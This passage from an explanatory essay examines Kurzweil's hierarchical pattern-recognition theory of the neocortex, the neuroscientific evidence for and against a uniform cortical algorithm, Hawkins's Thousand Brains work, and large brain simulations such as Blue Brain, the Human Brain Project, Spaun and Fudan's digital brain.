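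Kurzweil's summary, which Wadhawan quotes in a second post, describes the inputs as a list in a fixed order, even when the pattern is two-dimensional, like a face. One sign of this, Kurzweil thinks, is that people have trouble reciting the alphabet backwards. The recogniser stores each input's importance, expected size and expected variability in size. It combines these with the incoming signals to compute the probability that its pattern is present, and fires if that probability passes a threshold. It can fire even when some inputs are missing, which is how a person can recognise a half-hidden face.

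Signals also travel down the hierarchy. When nearly all of a recogniser's inputs are active, it signals the recognisers for the missing ones, which lowers their thresholds. Inhibitory signals, from above or below, make a recogniser less likely to fire when its pattern doesn't fit with the others.

The recognisers start out blank. When the neocortex receives a pattern that it doesn't recognise, it stores the pattern and connects it to the lower-level patterns that make it up. Kurzweil therefore thinks that experience builds the hierarchy, and that genes supply only the recognisers and a stock of unused connections.

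### Reading "APPLE"

Kurzweil's standard example is reading the word "APPLE". At the bottom level, some recognisers respond to horizontal strokes, others to diagonal strokes or curves. A crossbar and two slanted lines that meet at the top activate the recognisers for A. Those for P, L and E work the same way, and all the letter recognisers send their outputs to the recognisers for words. After receiving A, P, P and L, the APPLE recognisers send a signal down to the E recognisers, which will then respond even to a smudged E.

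Probability theory shows why this helps. The odds that a letter is an E, after looking at it, are

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the marks on the page would be if the letter were an E than if it were not. About one letter in eight of English text is an E, so without any context the odds are 1 to 7. Suppose that the smudge has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise to 3 to 7, a probability of 30%, and a recogniser with a threshold of 50% stays silent. After "APPL", though, an E might be as likely as not, since the word could also be "apply" or "appliance". The same smudge now gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and the recogniser fires. What Kurzweil describes as lowering a threshold is the same thing as starting from better odds.

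Kurzweil's scheme may count the same evidence twice. If the last letter is really a smudged Y, the expectation of "APPLE" may make an E recogniser fire, and the APPLE recogniser may then treat that E as independent confirmation. Belief propagation, an established method, avoids this by excluding from each message any information that came from its recipient. Kurzweil's summary includes no such rule, though people do sometimes misread words this way.

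The example works well because words consist of letters, which consist of strokes. Kurzweil says in the TED talk that a recogniser five levels higher might detect from a fabric, a voice and a perfume that his wife has entered the room. He places recognisers for irony, humour and beauty ten levels above that. Nobody has listed the parts of irony as one can list the strokes in an A, so the higher levels remain a conjecture.

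### The resemblance to speech recognition

Kurzweil thinks that the mathematically optimal way to compute these probabilities is a hidden Markov model, which he had used in his speech recognition business. Such a model treats speech as the product of a sequence of hidden states, such as the sounds a speaker intends, which a program has to infer from a recording. If sₜ is the state at time t and oₜ the sound recorded then, the probability of a whole sequence is the product over time of

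P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P(oₜ | sₜ)

The first factor is the chance of moving from one state to the next, and the second is the chance that the state produces the recorded sound. The program looks for the words that make the recording most probable. In a hierarchical model, each state can contain a smaller model of the same kind, so a word contains speech sounds and each speech sound contains shorter stages.

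The theory closely follows the hidden Markov model. An ordered list of inputs corresponds to a sequence of states, and a prediction passed down corresponds to the chance of a transition. Size, such as the length of a vowel, corresponds to the time spent in a state. If a state has probability a of continuing at each step, it lasts 1/(1 − a) steps on average. With a = 0.9, the average is ten steps, but the standard deviation is about 9.5 steps and the most likely length is a single step. Real vowels vary less in length than that. Three states in a row, each with a = 0.7, also last ten steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. So a recogniser that stores size and its variability separately, as Kurzweil wants, needs more than the simplest version of the model.

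Kurzweil's design for an artificial mind relies on more than pattern recognisers. Du Castel (2015), in *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, points out that it has a separate "critical thinking module", which checks patterns for consistency, and another module that uses metaphors to create new patterns. Genetic algorithms, which keep the best of many random variations, set the parameters, and linear programming organises the recognisers. Kurzweil therefore leaves to separate modules some of the abilities a sceptic would most want a theory of thought to explain, such as checking for contradictions and finding analogies.

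Du Castel tries to do without the extra modules by replacing the hidden Markov models with probabilistic grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. He also uses the same pattern for action and recognition, so the pattern for a circle can guide either drawing or spotting one. Kurzweil had mentioned that his models could run in both directions but left this out of the theory. Du Castel's examples are small, such as drawing shapes and mixing red and green, and he proposes ways to validate his theory but doesn't claim to have validated it.

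Speech recognition was good evidence that hierarchical models of this kind were useful. But in November 2012, the month Kurzweil's book came out, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues from four research groups reported that deep neural networks did better than the standard method of matching sounds to states. Kurzweil was unimpressed by neural networks at the time.

### How many recognisers?

Kurzweil's figure of about 300 million recognisers is an estimate, although he said in the TED talk that he had "actually counted" them. Wadhawan gives the arithmetic. About 500,000 cortical columns (small vertical groups of neurons) with 60,000 neurons each make 30 billion neurons, which at 100 neurons per recogniser gives 300 million.

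Kurzweil's figure of 30 billion neurons in the human cortex is almost double the usual estimate of 16 billion, which would make only 160 million recognisers at 100 neurons each. Counts from individual brains range from 7 to 32 billion neurons, or 70 to 320 million recognisers, so his figure is near the top of the range. He also claims, in O'Keefe's *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), that the neocortex makes up 80% of the human brain. This is about right by weight, but the neocortex has only about a fifth of the brain's neurons.

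An error of a factor of two would do little harm to the theory, but the assumption that each group of 100 neurons stores one pattern matters more. Kurzweil thinks the brain stores a familiar face thousands of times, in different lights and with different expressions. If a typical pattern had 1,000 copies, 160 million recognisers would hold only 160,000 different patterns. That would barely be enough, since an adult knows tens of thousands of words, as well as faces, places, tunes and skills.

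A brain could store far more if each neuron took part in many patterns, and many neurons seem to. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, found that neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys often responded to combinations of task features. The best evidence for something like Kurzweil's recognisers comes from *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005), which describes a neuron that responded to very different pictures of the actress Halle Berry and also to her written name. But that neuron was in the medial temporal lobe, a memory region that includes the hippocampus. The researchers could also show each patient only a small selection of pictures, so they could not tell what else might have made it fire.

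### Evidence for one cortical method

"Neocortex is neocortex," Kurzweil told O'Keefe. "It all runs the same algorithm." The idea comes from the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s, he lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's cortex that deals with touch and found that neurons directly above and below one another tended to respond to the same kind of stimulus at the same place on the body. In *An Organizing Principle for Cerebral Function* (1978), he proposed that the whole neocortex consists of repeated vertical units, the smallest of which contain roughly 100 neurons. He argued that all the units process their inputs in much the same way, and that one area handles vision while another handles hearing because they connect to different sense organs.

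Experiments on ferrets gave this idea its most striking support. In *Experimentally induced visual projections into auditory thalamus and cortex*, Sur, Garraghty and Roe (1988) removed some of the usual targets of the fibres from the eye in newborn ferrets and cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which then passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. Neurons there came to respond to light, and later work found that many responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do.

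In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), von Melchner, Pallas and Sur then tested what such ferrets perceived. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go to one spout for a sound and another for a light, using lights that the normal side could see. When they showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went to the spout for light.

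These results show that a piece of cortex can learn to handle a sense it did not evolve for, though the map of edge angles in the rewired cortex was less orderly than a normal one. Newborn ferrets have very immature brains, so the new input may have changed how the cortex developed, not just supplied different data to a finished circuit. Vision and hearing are also both senses, so the experiments provide no direct evidence that the areas used for planning or language work in the same way.

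Kurzweil also drew on work from the laboratory of Henry Markram, who is better known for his large brain simulations. In *A synaptic organizing principle for cortical neuronal groups* (2011), Perin, Berger and Markram recorded from up to twelve neurons at once in slices of rat cortex. Two neurons were more likely to connect if they shared many neighbours, and the researchers inferred from this that the cells form groups of a few dozen. Members of a group were typically more than a tenth of a millimetre apart, with other groups interlaced between them. The grouping followed the same rule in different animals, so the researchers thought it did not depend on individual experience. They speculated that the groups are innate building blocks and that memory combines them.

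This fits Kurzweil's theory fairly well, since he also thinks that recognisers are interwoven and innate, with learning in the connections between them. But a few dozen neurons is fewer than 100, and the recordings covered one type of neuron in one layer of one area. Perin and colleagues also didn't test whether each group detects a pattern. Ko, Hofer and colleagues (2011) came closer in *Functional specificity of local synaptic connections in neocortical networks*. They found that neurons in the mouse visual cortex were more likely to connect if they responded to similar images, but this tendency doesn't show that the neurons divide into separate recognisers.

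### Evidence against it

The neocortex varies from place to place. In 1909 Korbinian Brodmann divided it into some fifty areas by the appearance of their layers. Newer methods find differences between the cells themselves. In *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas*, Tasic, Yao and colleagues (2018) sorted 23,822 cells from a visual area and a motor area of the mouse cortex into 133 types by their gene activity. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neuron, but most types of excitatory neuron occurred in only one of them.

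Excitatory neurons carry a region's output to other parts of the brain, so some of these differences may reflect where the signals go rather than how the region computes. Differences in neuron size are harder to explain this way. Guy Elston's studies of macaques found that a typical pyramidal cell in parts of the prefrontal cortex has more than ten times as many spines as one in the primary visual cortex. Spines are the small bumps that receive most excitatory synapses. A cell with ten times as many inputs might still follow the same rule, or it might do things that the smaller cell cannot.

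Researchers even disagree about whether the number of neurons under a given area of cortex is uniform. Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The basic uniformity in structure of the neocortex*, counted about 110 neurons under a tiny patch of surface in five species, with the visual cortex of primates as the main exception. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, found that the number under a fixed area varied about threefold between primate species. Carlo and Stevens (2013), in *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited*, repeated the original counts with modern methods, confirmed them, and suggested that tissue shrinkage had misled the critics. But even a constant count would be weak evidence for a common algorithm, since two chips with the same number of transistors can do different things.

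The column has problems as a unit too. Horton and Adams (2005), in *The cortical column: a structure without a function*, note that some squirrel monkeys have clear bands of cortex that favour one eye and others have none, with no known effect on their sight. Neurons that lie above one another do often share preferences, but Horton and Adams argue that nobody has found what the column contributes. This is less of a problem for Kurzweil than for Mountcastle, because Kurzweil's recognisers don't need physical boundaries, though the lack of boundaries makes them harder to find.

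Kurzweil also claims too much for the neocortex as a whole, crediting the older parts of the brain mainly with drives and motivations. Thinking also depends on these older parts. After surgeons removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953, he could still talk and reason, but he could form almost no new lasting memories of events. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, help select actions and learn from reward.

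In his TED talk, Kurzweil said that animals without a neocortex could not learn new behaviours in their lifetimes. This is false. Birds have no layered neocortex, but *Shaping of hooks in New Caledonian crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) describes a captive crow that bent straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *A cortex-like canonical circuit in the avian forebrain* (Stacho, Herold and colleagues, 2020) reports that part of the forebrain in pigeons and owls has repeated circuits somewhat like those of the cortex. If so, repeated circuits may still be important to intelligence, but they are not unique to mammals.

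### The reviews

The psychologist Gary Marcus made the most useful scientific criticism in his *New Yorker* review, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012). He asked whether Kurzweil's theory predicts anything about human behaviour that earlier theories did not. Kurzweil could have built a computer model and compared its behaviour with people's, but he did not. Instead he compared the theory with brain anatomy, including a recent and disputed finding that the brain's fibres form a three-dimensional grid. Marcus replied that the brain can be structured without having the structure Kurzweil suggests, and that the hard part is explaining what the structure does.

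Marcus also considered the theory too general. Rodents presumably recognise patterns in a hierarchy too, but they don't talk, and the theory doesn't explain why people do. He didn't find it original either, because it resembled the neocognitron, a model of vision from 1980, and a more recent theory by the entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins. Kurzweil named his size parameters as the most important difference from Hawkins's theory, but Marcus thought this would convince few people. He concluded that Kurzweil had reverse engineered "his own companies' computer systems" and presented the result as a theory of mind.

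Other reviewers noticed the same thing. The New Atlantis quotes Ari Schulman's judgement that the theory is a minor variation on ideas Kurzweil had used decades earlier to build text-recognition systems. Kurzweil had reason to think his method worked on speech before he looked for it in the cortex, so the success of his products was not independent evidence for the theory. This origin doesn't make the theory false, and an engineer who has built a working recogniser may well see something about the brain that a biologist would miss.

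One of Marcus's arguments is weaker now than when he made it. He wrote that hierarchical pattern recognisers "still stink", citing a Google system that had learned to detect cats in videos but scored only 15.8% at sorting images into 20,000 categories. Random guessing would have scored 0.005%, and the result was a large improvement on earlier systems. Image recognition improved very quickly in the following years. Marcus had a stronger argument about IBM's Watson, which Wadhawan treats as proof of the theory. Watson combined statistical methods with many others, some of them from symbolic logic.

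The philosopher Colin McGinn rejected the theory's central claim in *Homunculism* (2013), a review for *The New York Review of Books*. An extract in Berfrois' *Mind Out* includes his summary of the theory, that pattern recognition is the essence of mind. He argued that recognition belongs to perception, where a stimulus is present to recognise. On his account, someone in Miami who thinks about London isn't recognising London, and imagining, intending, calculating and feeling pain aren't cases of recognition either.

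Kurzweil's book already partly answers McGinn's objection. Kurzweil thinks that remembering reactivates the patterns used in perceiving, and that in undirected thought one pattern triggers another without any outside stimulus. A hidden Markov model can likewise generate a sequence as well as recognise one. The mechanism could therefore produce a thought about London in someone who is in Miami. But "recognition" is then a poor name for what it does, and du Castel's addition of activation in effect concedes this point to McGinn. Whether the mechanism is enough for reasoning is a separate question that depends on evidence about what people and machines can do. *Kurzweil's Phantasms*, published in First Things, raises a related doubt by accusing Kurzweil of confusing concepts with mental images. A person can picture only a particular triangle, but the concept of a triangle covers all of them.

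McGinn also objected to describing neurons as sending signals or processing information, because he thought only people do such things (quoted in Piippo, 2013, *Neuroscience and the Homunculus Fallacy*). Joe Herbert, a Cambridge neuroscientist, disagreed, writing in a letter to The New York Review of Books that groups of neurons do recognise and understand, and that the brain generates the mind "as wings enable flight". McGinn answered that although wings enable flight, it is the bird that flies. He accepted that mental activity depends entirely on the brain.

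This dispute matters to the philosophy of mind, but an engineer can ignore it, because the whole theory can be stated in terms of firing rates, thresholds and probabilities, without describing neurons as seeing or shouting. Whether a machine built to that specification worked would not depend on who was right about the wording.

### Hawkins and the Thousand Brains Project

Hawkins did more than Kurzweil to turn the idea of a common cortical algorithm into models that others could test. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Cortical Micro-circuits* (George and Hawkins, 2009) describes his earlier theory, Hierarchical Temporal Memory. Each unit detects inputs that occur together and uses Markov chains to record which combinations tend to follow which. The units exchange probabilities by belief propagation. George and Hawkins worked out how the layers of the cortex might carry out these calculations,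 used the resulting circuit to model how people see edges that aren't there, and listed predictions for experimenters to test.

*Draft White Paper 2014*, which describes the same technology, treats the uniform appearance of cortical circuits as evidence that they share a common set of algorithms. Hawkins kept that premise but later changed his mind about what the repeated unit does. In *A Theory of How Columns in the Neocortex Enable Learning the Structure of the World* (2017), Hawkins, Ahmad and Cui proposed that a single column can learn complete models of objects by combining each sensation with its location on the object, as a person might learn a coffee cup by moving one finger over it. In their simulations, a single small column learned to recognise hundreds of objects.

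Columns that sense different parts of an object can then vote on what it is. Suppose someone knows 100 objects, and each touch rules out nine tenths of the remaining wrong candidates. With one finger, about ten wrong candidates remain after the first touch, one after the second, and usually none after the third. Three fingers touching different places at once can identify the object in a single grasp. Hawkins calls this the Thousand Brains theory because thousands of columns each hold their own model of the same object.

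Hawkins suggests that columns keep track of location using something like grid cells, neurons near the hippocampus that fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing conceptual knowledge in humans with a gridlike code*, found a matching signal in several regions of the human cortex while people navigated an abstract "space" of birds with different neck and leg lengths. But brain scans average over huge numbers of neurons, so they cannot show that every column has its own grid cells, which his theory requires.

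In Kurzweil's theory, each recogniser stores one pattern, and the cortex recognises whole objects only after several levels of the hierarchy. Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay (2025), in *Hierarchy or Heterarchy?*, argue that even the first sensory areas of the cortex can recognise whole objects, and that higher areas learn how objects combine, as when a cup has a logo printed on it. Kurzweil and Hawkins both start from a uniform cortex but give quite different accounts of its algorithm. If the cortex is uniform, researchers have fewer circuits to explain, but they still have to work out what the circuit computes.

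The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Hawkins's company Numenta and is now a separate non-profit, is building AI on these principles. Its first system, Monty, is named after Mountcastle and consists of modules that act as columns. Each module receives input from a small sensor moving over an object, learns what it finds at each location, and votes with other modules on what the object is and which way it is facing.

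Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty in simulation on the 77 household objects of a standard robotics collection. The system had to identify each object and its orientation, including orientations it had not met in training. Voting between modules let it reach an answer with fewer movements. They also reported that Monty compared favourably with vision transformers, a common type of neural network for images, in how quickly it learned, how little computation it needed, and how well it kept old knowledge while learning new objects one at a time.

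These advantages matter because ordinary neural networks trained in that way are well known for forgetting earlier material. But Monty's designers built in machinery for tracking positions in three dimensions, which closely suits the task and which a general-purpose network has to learn from examples. Monty is the kind of working model that Marcus wanted from Kurzweil. So far its published successes are in recognising solid objects, and there has been no comparable test of Hawkins's larger claim that the same modules could handle language and abstract thought.

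## Large brain simulations, 2005 to 2025

Kurzweil and Hawkins started with a theory of what the cortex does and looked for cells that could do it, whereas Henry Markram, whose recordings from rat cortex Kurzweil cited, started with the cells. In 2005 IBM and Markram's institution, the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland, agreed to simulate brain tissue on the fastest supercomputer of the time, in what they called the Blue Brain Project. In a 2009 lecture Markram promised a simulation of a human brain within ten years. He and others then received enough money and computing power to test how far a simulation could get if its builders reproduced the biology and left the function to emerge from it.

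### Building from the bottom up

A bottom-up simulation starts with a model of a single neuron. The simplest in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the whole cell as one leaky store of electric charge:

C dV/dt = −g(V − V₀) + I

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and V₀ is the level it returns to without input. C measures how much charge the membrane holds, g how fast the charge leaks, and I the current from synapses and other sources. When V reaches a threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. More realistic models need far more computing per cell because they divide a neuron's branches into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage and mix of ion channels, the molecular gates that let current through the membrane.

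Next, the builders connect the neurons. A few models of small animals use measured wiring diagrams, but nobody has one for a whole mammalian cortex. Builders therefore estimate how often one type of cell connects to another at a given distance, and a program draws connections at random to fit those estimates. They use measured synapse strengths where these exist and plausible values elsewhere.

Finally, the builders run the model and compare its firing rates, rhythms and responses with recordings from real tissue. If these match, they conclude that their guesses were close enough, at least for the kinds of activity they compared.

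### Blue Brain's piece of cortex

It was unclear from the start how to tell whether such a project was succeeding. Dharmendra Modha, a researcher at IBM, announced a simulation of a mouse brain in 2007 and one of a cat brain in 2009. Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer, copied to reporters, calling the cat simulation a scam because its neurons were too crude. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought this cast doubt on Markram's project too. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, an extract from his book, he praised the realism of Blue Brain's neurons but complained of "the lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success." He wrote that anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

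The project's main result came six years after the lecture. In *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*, Markram, Muller and colleagues (2015) modelled 0.29 cubic millimetres of a two-week-old rat's cortex, in the area that handles touch from the hind limb. The model contained about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons.

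The team recorded and stained more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat cortex, but only 1,009 came out well enough to reconstruct digitally. They sorted the cells into 55 types by shape and made varied copies to fill the volume. Combining shape with firing pattern gave 207 types. For each type, an algorithm adjusted the density of 13 classes of ion channel until the model cell fired like a real one.

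To wire the cells, a program found all of the points, about 638 million, where one neuron's axon came close enough to another's branches to form a synapse. It kept about 6% of them, chosen so that the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the axon matched measurements.

The data on synapse strength were the poorest. The cell types could form 1,941 kinds of connection, and nobody had measured the strength of the vast majority. Where measurements existed, the simulated synapses came out too weak. The team attributed this to a known error in the experiments and raised the strengths, about threefold for excitatory connections and twofold for inhibitory ones, until the responses matched. They then applied the average corrected strengths to whole classes of connection. When they tested these averages on ten kinds of connection they hadn't used to calculate them, the correlation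 with real responses was 0.6, so the model accounted for a little over a third of the variation.

Markram and colleagues write that the simulation reproduced a range of experiments "without parameter tuning". The claim is fair if it means they did not adjust the finished network to obtain each result, although they had tuned its parts. Their best result concerned calcium in the fluid around the cells. At the concentration normally used in experiments on brain slices, the simulated tissue fired in synchronised bursts about once a second. At the lower concentration found in living brains, it fired irregularly. The team then lowered the calcium in real slices and saw the same change. The model also suggested that this change occurs because less calcium weakens excitatory synapses more than inhibitory ones.

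The simulation made a real prediction about the tissue, but not about what the tissue does for a rat. The team estimated that 80% of the synapses on these neurons come from cells outside the modelled volume, so the simulation ran without most of its normal input. It received no signals from a leg, had no task to perform, and left out the long-term changes in synapses through which a rat learns.

### The Human Brain Project

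In October 2013 Markram's ambition became part of one of the largest research programmes the European Union has ever funded. The programme's stated aims were broader than his promise. In a 2012 summary, quoted in Human Brain Project's *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, the consortium proposed to lay "the technical foundations for a new model of ICT-based brain research" (ICT is information and communication technology). It hoped this would lead to a better understanding of the brain, new treatments and brain-like computers. The summary does not mention a simulated human brain, which was the part of the project the public had heard about.

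Science Times (2023) reports that the Human Brain Project began with a pledge of one billion euros and received 607 million. Official documents disagree on how much of the 607 million came from the EU. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a report for the European Commission, describes all of it as EU funding. The project's own *Spotlights on major achievements* (2023) says that it includes contributions from partners, and the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit* puts the EU's share at 406 million. The lower figure is more likely to be right, since the project's own accounts separate EU funding from partners' contributions.

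In July 2014 more than a hundred neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter protesting against the Human Brain Project, whose leaders had decided to drop much of the research on cognition from its core. Several hundred more soon signed it. The signatories called the project's approach too narrow, criticised its management and threatened to boycott its funding calls. Their complaint was partly about money and control, but it also had a scientific basis. Modellers use research on cognition to work out what a brain simulation should be able to do. Without it, they can check a simulation only against the activity of cells, and they lose what David Marr considered the best guide to the brain's algorithms.

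In March 2015, a mediation committee largely agreed with the Human Brain Project's critics, and the project replaced its executive leadership, which had included Markram. Katrin Amunts, who maps the structure of the human brain, was scientific director from 2016 until funding ended in September 2023. Under the new leadership, the project concentrated on shared tools, including a detailed digital atlas of the human brain, two computers with neuron-like hardware (SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS), and EBRAINS, an online collection of data, models and software.

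The assessment by Pipa and colleagues is very favourable. It counts more than 3,000 publications and 12 new companies, and finds that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. Those nine targets mostly measure how many institutions use EBRAINS or contribute to it, so exceeding them indicates that the tools are useful but is little evidence of how much better anyone understands the brain. The project delivered much of what the consortium had proposed in 2012, but neither it nor Blue Brain, which ended in December 2024, produced the simulated human brain that Markram had promised for 2019.

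### Spaun: starting from the task

A much smaller group had already built a brain model that could perform tasks. In 2012 Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada described Spaun in the *Science* paper *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain*. Spaun had 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, an eye that took in 28-by-28-pixel images, and a simulated arm that wrote its answers. Its builders first decided what each brain region should compute, then calculated the connections that would make neurons compute it.

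The calculation can be shown for a single number x. Give each neuron i in a group a different firing rate aᵢ(x) for each value of x. One can then estimate any reasonably smooth function f of that number from the rates:

f(x) ≈ Σ dᵢ aᵢ(x)

Least squares finds the weights dᵢ that minimize the error. The strength of the synapse from neuron i to neuron j in the next group is dᵢ multiplied by a number representing how strongly j should respond to f(x). The builder therefore has to know f before choosing any synapse, whereas the Blue Brain team chose synapses without knowing what the circuit computed.

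Spaun performed eight tasks with no changes to the model between them. It recognised handwritten digits and copied them in the original handwriting. It repeated lists of digits from memory, making more mistakes in the middle than at the ends, as people do. It could count on from a given number, and say which digit stood in a given place in a list. In a gambling task it learned by trial and error which of three options paid best. It could work out a rule from a few example inputs and outputs, and apply it to a new input. The hardest task resembled part of an intelligence test. Spaun was shown 1, 11, 111, then 4, 44, 444, then 5, 55, and had to write 555. It scored about as well as people on problems of this type.

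Spaun's performance is impressive for a model with one neuron for every 34,000 in a human brain. But Eliasmith's team had built in its abilities. Spaun could not learn a ninth task, and only the gambling task changed any of its synapses. It is good evidence that spiking neurons, arranged roughly like the regions of a brain, can carry out these procedures, but weaker evidence that people use the same ones, since other procedures might produce similar answers and errors. Spaun also illustrates what extracting principles from the brain would make possible, since researchers who can say what a region computes can build a model of it with surprisingly few neurons.

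### Eighty-six billion neurons

The largest simulation modelled on an actual human brain comes from Fudan University in Shanghai. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022, final version 2024), Lu, Du and colleagues used 14,012 graphics processors to run 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons with 47.8 trillion synapses. Each second of brain time took 65 to 119 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. The common description of the model as running at 1/120 of real speed comes from the slowest figure. According to Asimov Press, the run covered about five minutes of brain time.

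Lu and colleagues based their model's wiring on MRI scans of one co-author's brain. They divided his brain into about 24,000 small blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, with an average of 3.6 million per block. The probability that any two blocks were connected came from a type of scan that tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, though it cannot show in which direction the signals travel. Inside each block of cortex, the neurons followed a layout based on the visual cortex of cats. Neurons in the cortex received an average of 1,000 inputs, and those in the cerebellum 100. Lu and colleagues note that the real number can be as high as 10,000.

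They then set the strengths of the synapses using a smaller version with 200 million neurons. An algorithm adjusted the strengths, block by block, so that a blood-flow signal calculated from the model's activity followed the one recorded from the author at rest. The two signals had an average correlation of 0.93. Because the algorithm kept adjusting the strengths as the recording went on, the correlation shows that a model with so many adjustable parts can follow a brain signal, which is much easier than predicting one.

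In a more demanding test, the same person looked at pictures and rated how pleasant they were. Lu and colleagues worked out from his brain scans what input his primary visual area must have received, fed that into the model instead of the pictures, and let the activity spread. The average correlation between the model's activity and the real signal fell to 0.53 across the brain, and to about 0.35 in the brainstem. They also trained a statistical formula to predict his ratings from his real brain activity. When they applied the formula to the model's activity, its predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with his ratings over 30 pictures. Some information about his reactions had therefore spread through the model realistically, but it came from his brain, so the model was not judging the pictures.

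In November 2025 an American and Japanese team took the opposite approach, simulating fewer neurons in much more detail. They modeled the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with 158,976 nodes. The model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the conference paper listed by UEC (2025), the Japanese university that helped lead the work. It had nearly 300 times as many neurons as Blue Brain's piece of rat cortex, and it also represented each neuron as a branching tree of compartments. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that a second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute.

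The American partner, the Allen Institute, supplied measured cell properties and a map of the connections between regions, so this model uses better data than Fudan's. The institute says the simulated cortex is in a resting state. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on the model, called it "a technical milestone", which is fair. It shows that computers can run models of this size and detail, but nobody has claimed that the simulated cortex can do anything a mouse does.

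### Why size did not bring intelligence

The number of neurons has not been the main obstacle for some time. In 2012 Modha's group at IBM simulated 530 billion very simple neurons, six times as many as in a human brain. The simulation tested the computer's capacity, and nobody expected it to think.

These simulations lack the right values for their parameters. Fudan's model has about two billion synapses for every block whose signal the team could measure, so nearly everything about an individual synapse comes from an assumed distribution. Blue Brain had far better data on cells but still had to fill in most synapse strengths with averages. Averages can be adequate for modeling a gas, but they work badly for a system that has learned. Shuffling the weights within each layer of a trained neural network preserves their average and distribution but destroys the network's skill. A brain model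 with realistic statistics but random details has much the same problem.

Kurzweil would let the model learn the missing details, but that requires a learning rule, and neither the 2015 Blue Brain model nor Fudan's had one for lasting changes in synapses. A learning rule is not enough by itself. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* describes an earlier model of the whole cortex by Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, which had 22 types of neuron, synapses that changed with activity and a simulated reward signal. It produced brain-like rhythms and spontaneous activity, but it was extremely sensitive to its starting state and developed no useful skill. Seung noted that Markram and Modha had also modeled changes in synaptic strength, but that researchers understood these changes much less well than electrical signals. They understood even less about how neurons grow new connections. A simulation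 also needs something to learn from, such as a body and an environment, or at least a large supply of examples.

Comparing simulations with recordings can't make up for these gaps, because the measurements are too coarse. A group of 100 neurons with ten active at once has about 17 trillion possible patterns of activity, all with the same average. A brain scan that measures only the average cannot distinguish them, though the pattern may carry the information. Circuits with very different parameters can also produce the same rhythm, as Marder's laboratory showed in crabs. Jonas and Kording found rhythms that looked brain-like even in a video-game chip. A simulation can therefore pass all the usual tests of average activity without computing anything recognisable as thought.

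The simulations count against the idea that intelligence will appear once a model has enough neurons with roughly the right anatomy. They also show that faster computers, the most accurate part of Kurzweil's forecast, do little for this route without the data that Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap calls for. No emulation has yet had that data, so the simulations don't show that whole brain emulation is impossible. Nor do they refute Kurzweil, who said in 2011 that he was not proposing to simulate a brain without understanding it.

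### Simulations as scientific tools

Defenders reply that critics are judging these models by the wrong standard. Most people who build them today want instruments for neuroscience and medicine, and these don't have to be intelligent. In a simulation, an experimenter can read every voltage, silence any type of cell and repeat a run from the same starting point. The Allen Institute hopes to use its simulated mouse cortex to study how seizures and the damage in Alzheimer's disease spread through a network.

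Blue Brain later enlarged its model to about 4.2 million neurons, and Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) describe the model's physiology in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*. *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* used 210,000 of those neurons to study the source of the electrical signal that electrodes record when a rat's whisker is flicked. The electrodes record the combined effect of many cells, and only a model lets researchers add up the contributions one by one. The study ran two versions of the circuit with somewhat different wiring, which is a sensible way to check whether a result depends on guesses about the connections.

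In EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*, Amunts says the vision was to use digital tools to change how neuroscience is done, and the Human Brain Project has a good case by that standard. But a medical model has to be shown to work in patients, and having more neurons doesn't necessarily help. The project's leading medical example, the Virtual Brain, was in a clinical trial for epilepsy treatment when Pipa and colleagues wrote their assessment. It is personalised with a patient's scans, and it usually represents a whole patch of brain with a few equations instead of simulating the neurons inside it. Its builders are assuming that, for the narrow question of where a seizure starts and spreads, Kurzweil was right about simpler models at higher levels.

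## Complete wiring diagrams, 1986 to 2026

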